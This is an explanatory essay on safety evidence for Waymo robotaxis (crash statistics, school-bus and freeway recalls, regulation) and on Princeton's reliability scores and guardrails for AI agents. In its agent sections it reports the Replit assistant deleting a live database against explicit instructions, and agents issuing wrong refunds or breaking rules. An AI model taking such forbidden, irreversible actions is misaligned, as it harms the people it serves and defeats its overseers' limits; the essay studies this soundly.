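Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who worked for Waymo, compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA and matched the human figures to the same vehicle types, road types and areas. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, with 96 per cent fewer causing an injury (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99) and 91 per cent fewer setting off an airbag (76 to 98).

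Waymo has since raised its claim to 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The uncertainty in this figure depends on how many crashes it is based on. For example, if human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had two, the reduction would be 95 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 82 to 99 per cent.

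These comparisons warrant caution. Waymo supplies the mileage, and its own staff did the analysis. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so researchers must estimate how many to add. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, and a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. These objections could shrink Waymo's advantage, but they seem unlikely to remove one this large. A more serious limitation is that the data end in January 2025. Waymo began offering public rides on freeways only in November 2025, as Paoletto (2026) notes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, so the data are a poor guide to how the cars behave there.

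In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to settle such questions. They used American rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The first row of the table uses the formula for failure-free test hours, with miles in place of hours.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
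|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

(The last row also assumes an 80 per cent chance that the test detects a real improvement of that size.)

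Waymo's software passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that pace it would have reached about 240 million by the end of November 2026, and the fleet has roughly doubled since. That is enough to answer Kalra and Paddock's questions about injuries and crashes, but not those about deaths. Driving 11 billion miles would take more than a century at two million a week. The 275 million miles in the first row are achievable but count only if they are driven without a death, and Waymo's cars have already been involved in fatal crashes that other drivers caused.

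The calculation also assumes that the software never changes. The release behind Waymo's school bus recall was in wide use for about nine weeks, or some 18 million miles at the 2025 pace. The long record therefore covers a series of different programs, and the current one drove only the last few million miles.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving round a stopped bus while children were getting off.

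Waymo explained the cause that December in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The new predictions sometimes led it to calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and it then drove the car past the flashing lights.

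The failure could happen even if neither the feature nor the new prediction method was faulty by itself, so it is a good example of the component interactions Leveson describes. Like Cruise's rule for pulling over, the feature was meant to reduce the harm done by stopping.

The first known event was on 22 September. Waymo installed a fix on all the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, and pointed out that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. Before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

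In a letter quoted by GovTech, the school district in Austin, Texas, described a car that drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

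On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the fix was complete, another empty Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, this time for a different reason. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how the car correctly stopped for the bus before any other vehicle did. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers.

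The November update may therefore have fixed the fault it was written for without removing the hazard, because a car could still wrongly pass a bus for another reason. The January case also shows a weakness in relying on a remote assistant. The car was already in a safe state and waiting would have taken perhaps a minute, but one wrong answer from the assistant led it to proceed. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a bus.

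On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", a review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

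Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If true, this is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also depend on a camera or police officer recording the car.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Waymo's later recalls followed a similar course: a group of incidents, a restriction or an update, and sometimes more incidents.

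| Recall | Vehicles | Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E034, May 2025 | 1,212 | Could hit gates and chains across the road | Software released in November 2024 |
| 25E084, December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus was still signalling | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| 26E026, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flood water on faster roads | Restrictions based on weather and maps, while Waymo developed a final remedy |
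| 26E035, June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed in freeway construction zones | Software update, 16–29 June 2026 |
| 26E086, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered and drove in closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; final remedy still in development |
| Second recall of November 2026 | 4,488 | Mishandled hand signals from police at junctions | Software update completed on 6 November 2026 |

Waymo's flooding recall began with an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that the car might not be able to cross and slowed the car, but did not stop it. Perception had worked, but the planned response was too weak. The same day, Waymo stopped sending cars to faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

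The freeway failures were more numerous. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars detect closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

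Waymo restricted freeway driving again and wrote an update to help its cars recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down when they might be in one. In an amended report, Waymo said it had also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that entered such a zone. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

It lasted less than five months. Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another Waymo briefly used the shoulder of Interstate 280 to try to pass police cars that were slowing traffic.

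California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It told KQED that the freeway service was an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite earlier restrictions and corrections (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo replied that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*). It also paused freeway driving in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. Before the pause, its cars had used freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

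Waymo's reply is accurate, but it is not very strong evidence of safety. Even if each entry into a closed lane had almost a one-in-four chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of 11 entries without one. The DMV did not need to wait for an injury to conclude that cars should not drive among road workers.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one of which covered the closed lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the other followed a collision at a junction. The car had followed an officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer. If the software dropped the instruction when the officer was out of view, the failure resembles the tracking errors in the Uber and Cruise accidents.

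### A good average and a bad pattern

These failures are consistent with a low crash rate because there were too few of them to affect the average much. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and causes about 15 injuries, 80 per cent fewer than the 77 human drivers would cause. Waymo's two freeway recalls involved 24 entries into closed lanes. If each had a 1 per cent chance of injuring someone, adding 24 such entries to the fleet's record would raise the expected total by about a quarter of an injury and reduce the advantage from 80 to 79.7 per cent. Even if all 24 injured someone, the fleet would still cause almost 50 per cent fewer injuries than human drivers.

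An average of this kind helps a passenger choose how to travel, but it is less useful to a worker behind the cones, who faces a danger the passenger does not. A safety case has to consider that danger separately, as aviation does with each failure condition.

Fifteen of the 24 freeway events happened on just three days, which also differs from what one would expect of human error. Human drivers vary, so a badly marked closure may confuse one in a hundred of them. Robotaxis running the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same cones from the same direction, so the software is a common cause of failure across the fleet. In its recall reports, Waymo estimates that 100 per cent of the affected vehicles have the defect, which is normal for a software mistake but would be unusual for a badly made part.

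Waymo's cars run the same software, so their incidents are harder to treat as isolated. If one car illegally passes a school bus, thousands of others may do the same. Police can fine a human driver for this, and the offence reveals little about other drivers. Waymo's Safety Board compared the company's rate of passing buses with the human rate, but that comparison leaves out whether the failures have a common cause. Two fleets can have equal rates even if only one has a single fault that engineers could remove from every car.

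Shared software also lets Waymo change its whole fleet's behaviour faster than anyone could correct the habits of 3,000 human drivers. The school bus update reached every vehicle in 12 days, and the flooding restrictions took effect on the day of the incident.

### Why a patch is hard to confirm

As with the repairs at Uber and Cruise, replaying the incidents that prompted an update shows only that the update handles those incidents. Engineers need new examples to find out whether it handles other incidents, and these accumulate slowly.

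To show with 95 per cent confidence that cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 varied closures with no entries. Seven cars driving through the same closure provide little more information than one. Simulation can supply more closures, but only of kinds somebody has thought to simulate. A period without failures on the road can also mislead. If the updated software still mishandled a closure once every ten weeks on average, there would be a one-in-four chance of seeing no failures in the first 14 weeks, the time between Waymo's return to freeways in June and the start of October, when the incidents in its next freeway recall began.

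Testing before release can also miss faults this rare. Waymo received 12 citations for passing school buses over roughly 18 million miles, or one per 1.5 million miles. At that rate, a trial of a million miles would have had about an even chance of producing none. The actual chance of catching the fault would depend on how much of the trial took place near schools when buses were running, and on whether anyone checked for behaviour that caused no crash.

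The software's structure adds to the problem. Automated driving normally uses learned components for prediction. Retraining them usually has side effects, and the rest of the software was tuned to the old predictions. Waymo's August release did not change the rule about blocking buses, but it changed the information that rule used. A reviewer who checked only the changed rules would have missed this.

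Updates often contain several changes. The school bus and construction-zone updates both included other improvements, so a fall in incidents would not show which change was responsible. If the rate later rose again, engineers would have less idea where to look.

### Limits added after the fact

Waymo's most reliable response was to restrict its cars' operational design domain, which works even when nobody understands the fault. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whether the software misreads the cones, gives them too little weight or fails in some way nobody has identified. A conventional program can easily enforce the limit by keeping freeways out of the route.

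The flooding restriction is weaker because Waymo has to predict which roads may flood and when, and a blocked drain can flood a road that no map marks as risky. The measures for planned construction zones have a similar gap, since a crew may close a lane at short notice after a crash. The car still needs a response that works when the prediction is wrong, such as stopping before water it cannot cross.

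Restrictions can also move risk elsewhere. A taxi that avoids the freeway takes ordinary streets, which have more junctions, pedestrians and cyclists. If the freeway service was safe apart from closures, the ban may prevent some accidents and cause others. But the software has a long record on city streets, whereas it had failed repeatedly around workers on the freeway.

The harder decision is when to lift a restriction. Waymo lifted its April limits after responding to the missed ramp signs, and in May its cars drove between cones. It resumed in June after an update aimed at construction zones, and the cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Each time, the company judged for itself that its response was sufficient. In California it must now give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Paoletto reports that Waymo plans to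 keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. This is a reasonable way to collect the evidence if the specialists watch more closely than Uber's operators did.

A restriction imposed after an incident also protects people only from later incidents. Aircraft makers have to set their limits before carrying passengers, while Waymo set its limits on flooding and construction zones after its cars had driven into both.

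### Recalls, permits and approval

The legal systems for automated driving differ mainly in how much a company must prove before carrying passengers.

| System | Before service | After a failure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The maker certifies its own vehicles | The maker files a recall, which NHTSA can review or demand | In force |
| California permits | The DMV issues permits for testing and deployment | The DMV can restrict or suspend them | In force |
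| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Requires a safety management system, a safety case and tests | Requires monitoring and reports of incidents | UN vehicle regulators scheduled a vote on the draft for June 2026 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | The government authorises each type of vehicle | It can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation | Became law in May 2024; the government planned to start the main scheme in late 2027 |

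The American recall process is not well suited to a fleet like Waymo's. It was designed for manufacturers that must persuade millions of owners to bring their cars in for repair. Waymo owns all its cars and can update them remotely, so it may finish a repair before it files the recall. It finished the school bus update 23 days before filing, and its recall over gates and chains covered software it had replaced six months earlier. Filing is still useful because it makes the fault public and gives NHTSA a stated remedy to check. But NHTSA opened its review of the school bus remedy almost a year after Waymo had completed the update.

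California acted within two days of the Burlingame incident because its permits let it restrict a service before the cause is known. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) notes that the restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing. Under a permit, the company must also show that it may resume. The restriction did not apply outside California, so road workers in Phoenix depended on Waymo's decision to pause there too.

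The UN draft would require more of this evidence in advance. It has two versions, one for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, as in Europe, and one for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Even after a favourable vote, the second version would bind American companies only if NHTSA wrote it into federal rules.

Britain's Act requires safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes careless drivers. A careful and competent driver would have waited for the school bus in Austin, although five human drivers passed it on the same morning as the Waymo did.

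Prior approval would not have prevented every failure described here. A routine release introduced the school bus fault into cars that had been carrying passengers for years. To catch the fault, an authority that had already approved the cars would have had to recognise a new prediction method as a significant change and ask what else depended on it. Reviewing every release in full would also delay repairs. A better rule would let a company narrow its operational design domain immediately, but require independent evidence before it widened the domain again.

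## Measuring whether AI agents fail predictably

It is harder to set boundaries for an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, than for a robotaxi, which a company can keep off freeways. An agent may search the web, run code or change a customer's booking, and nobody can list every request it will receive.

Developers usually report the share of test tasks that an agent completes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University argue that this figure doesn't show whether the agent behaves the same way each time or how much harm its failures do. One of their examples is an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They derived 12 scores for agents from four demands that recur in aviation, nuclear power, rail and other safety-critical industries.

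### Four demands and their scores

*Consistency* means doing the same thing when given the same task again. For the main score, the researchers run each task several times, work out the share of successes, p, and average this quantity over all the tasks:

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs of the same task has p = 0.8 and scores 0.36. Three successes in five score 0.04, while five successes or five failures score 1. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60 per cent of their runs on ten tasks. One always solves the same six tasks, so it scores 1, and its owner can give the other four to a person. The other solves every task three times in five, so it scores 0.04, and its owner cannot tell which runs will fail. Further scores compare the types, order and cost of the agent's actions.

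*Robustness* compares accuracy under changed conditions with normal accuracy. An agent that normally solves 60 per cent of tasks but only 54 per cent when users word them differently scores 0.9. The researchers also changed data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and made tools fail.

*Predictability* concerns the agent's own estimate, from 0 to 100, of how likely its answer is to be right. *Calibration* measures whether these estimates match the success rate. *Discrimination* measures whether successes get higher estimates than failures. An agent that solves 70 tasks in 100 and always reports 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates cannot be used to identify the 30 failures. An agent that reports 99 per cent for every success and 95 per cent for every failure is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 97 per cent would separate the two perfectly.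 The overall predictability score is the Brier score, which penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

For *safety*, another language model reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules. It grades their severity, which the researchers convert to weights of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The score is:

1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score by averaging the three dimensions other than safety. They leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that commits the most severe kind of violation in one run out of 100 still scores 0.99 for safety, which would raise almost any average. They recommend treating safety as a separate condition that an agent must meet.

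### Fifteen models on two sets of tasks

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, still listed the same 15 in late November 2026, so there are no results for later models.

The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also acted as airline customer-service staff in τ-bench, where a simulated customer makes a request and the agent succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. It also blocked three ways agents could find the GAIA answers, including through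 copies posted online.

The researchers ran each task five times. Where possible, they set the models' "temperature" to zero, which minimises randomness in their choice of words. Unlike the frozen networks that aviation regulators are considering, the agents still gave different results from run to run, partly because computers round numbers differently when servers are busy.

### What improved

Accuracy rose quickly over the two years, but Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Consistency improved little, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but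 in a different order.

Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but sensitivity to wording varied widely. The result for failing tools is weaker than it looks. The test program interfered with 20 per cent of tool calls, but according to the published procedure it then retried each affected call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of recovery on successive retries. About a tenth of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have reached the agent, or roughly 2 per cent of all calls.

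The next table compares three models on the airline tasks, using data from Princeton's pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency of outcome | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
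| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Robustness | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.973 |
| Safety | 0.551 | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Overall reliability, without safety | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

These percentages fit three runs per task better than five. For example, 79.5 per cent is 62 successes in 78 runs, but no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that figure. With three runs, the consistency scores would mean that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven. A difference of one task is too small to show a trend.

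### Is reliability separate from accuracy?

The consistency formula partly explains why reliability seems to lag behind accuracy. A model that always fails a task scores 1. If its successor solves the task four times in five, the score falls to 0.36. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA includes an agent with 25.7 per cent accuracy and an overall reliability of 0.82. GPT-5.5 is far more accurate, at 62.8 per cent, but Princeton's *Agent* page for that model lists a reliability of only 0.79, because its consistency is 0.61. The lower score is still useful to an owner, because an agent that always fails is more predictable than one that sometimes succeeds, but it does not mean that GPT-5.5 is the worse choice for the work.

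The predictability score, in contrast, tends to rise with accuracy. An agent that succeeds in a fraction a of its runs and always reports a as its confidence has a Brier score of 1 − a(1 − a). At GPT-5.5's accuracy on the airline tasks, this gives 0.837. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, so its confidence estimates for individual tasks predicted success only slightly better than its average success rate would have.

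Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true of an agent that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from perfect and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. This is a good reason to measure consistency and discrimination, but a weaker reason to rely on an overall score that combines them with accuracy.

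Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time. The researchers reply that users can change the weights or leave out a dimension. This is reasonable, but it means a company should set a minimum for each score that matters to its application, instead of one for overall reliability.

The predictability scores are also of limited practical use because the researchers asked for the agent's confidence after it had finished the task. A low estimate can prompt someone to check an answer before using it, but it comes too late to stop the agent from issuing a refund or deleting a database.

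### What an average cannot establish

The safety scores in the table are averages, so they reveal little about the worst outcome. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five of its 78 runs (6.4 per cent), with an average severity of 0.6. Since the two lower weights are 0.25 and 0.5, at least one violation must have received the highest weight, yet the safety score is 0.962. Four violations of the lowest severity would reduce the score as much as one of the highest.

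Even a perfect result would be only weak evidence that serious violations are rare. By the formula for failure-free tests, 78 independent runs without a serious violation would rule out only rates above about 4 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Repeated runs of the same 26 tasks are not fully independent, so they provide less evidence. An airline would need about 30,000 varied conversations without a serious violation to show a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, and it would need a judge that could recognise every serious violation. The judge in the study was GPT-4o, an older language model, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that its reliability is a concern.

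They offer their scores as a first step, not as failure rates. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. They argue that nobody has yet agreed what counts as a failure for an agent, which tasks it will face or what its operating conditions are. They note that software engineers also counted defects before mature theories of reliability existed.

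This is a fair defence of measuring now. The researchers also say their metrics could have revealed the weaknesses behind the Replit incident and two others before release, but they matched the metrics to these failures afterwards and did not test the systems involved. A test would have exposed Replit's failure only if it had given the assistant a chance to delete a database.

### Listing failures when the software is a language model

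The scores do not provide a list of failure modes, and some specialists doubt that the usual methods can. Khlaaf's 2023 report for the security company Trail of Bits, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticises AI researchers for borrowing failure modes and effects analysis and fault trees from hardware engineering. These methods assume random failures, whereas software faults are systematic. Khlaaf adds that analysing components one at a time misses behaviour that emerges only in the whole system, much as Leveson argues.

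The criticism holds for failure rates and lists of broken parts, but it applies less to lists of failures by function, which engineers can write without knowing how a model works. For the airline agent, the Princeton team checked for four such failures: changing a booking without permission, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping the identity check, and giving in to a customer who wants an exception to the rules. Engineers can use this list to decide where to put limits, even though it doesn't show which conversations will trigger each failure.

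A general-purpose assistant has no such short list, because its functions depend on what each user asks for. Khlaaf considers the risks of general models intractable to evaluate without a defined operating envelope. She proposes giving AI systems an operational design domain, as developers do for automated cars. Engineers would then assess the hazards of the whole system within that domain.

Even a good list of failure modes can become outdated. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases depend on known failure modes and a stable design, whereas developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it. The company responsible for an agent may also rent the model from a supplier that updates it without notice, which leaves the company with test results for a model it no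 longer uses. It would need a contract that fixes the version, or a new round of tests after each update.

### What guardrails can limit

A *guardrail* is a check outside the language model that screens its inputs or outputs, or blocks some of its actions. It serves the same purpose as a run-time monitor for a neural network that steers an aircraft.

If an agent's account has no permission to delete anything, and the agent cannot change its own permissions, nothing the model writes can delete the data. Similarly, a short conventional program can compare each refund with the amount the customer paid and send any refund above $500 to a supervisor. An instruction in the model's prompt is a much weaker protection because the model may not follow it, as happened in the Replit incident.

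These limits need to cover the total effect of an agent's actions as well as each action. The designers of MCAS limited each command but not the total. Similarly, an agent restricted to $500 per refund could still pay out $5,000 in ten refunds, so the program also needs limits per customer and per day. A rule also covers only the actions its writers considered. Rabanser and colleagues note that rule-based monitors can offer formal guarantees but may miss new kinds of failure.

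Guardrails are less dependable when the harm comes from what the agent writes. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. A limit on payments would not have caught this error. A program could show the official policy instead of letting the model describe it, but checking free text usually requires another language model. Rabanser and colleagues warn that such a monitor has the same weaknesses as the agent it supervises. If both misread the same sentence, the monitor will approve the mistake.

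A guardrail also needs time to act and a safe alternative to the action it blocks. The airline's agent can hold a refund until a supervisor has looked at it. But if a language model and its checker take two seconds to produce and check a steering command, a car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres in that time. If the checker then rejects the command, a separate controller must already be able to steer the car. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, assessed proposals to use language models in control tasks in cars and found significant challenges that limit how well they work in real-time, safety-critical settings.
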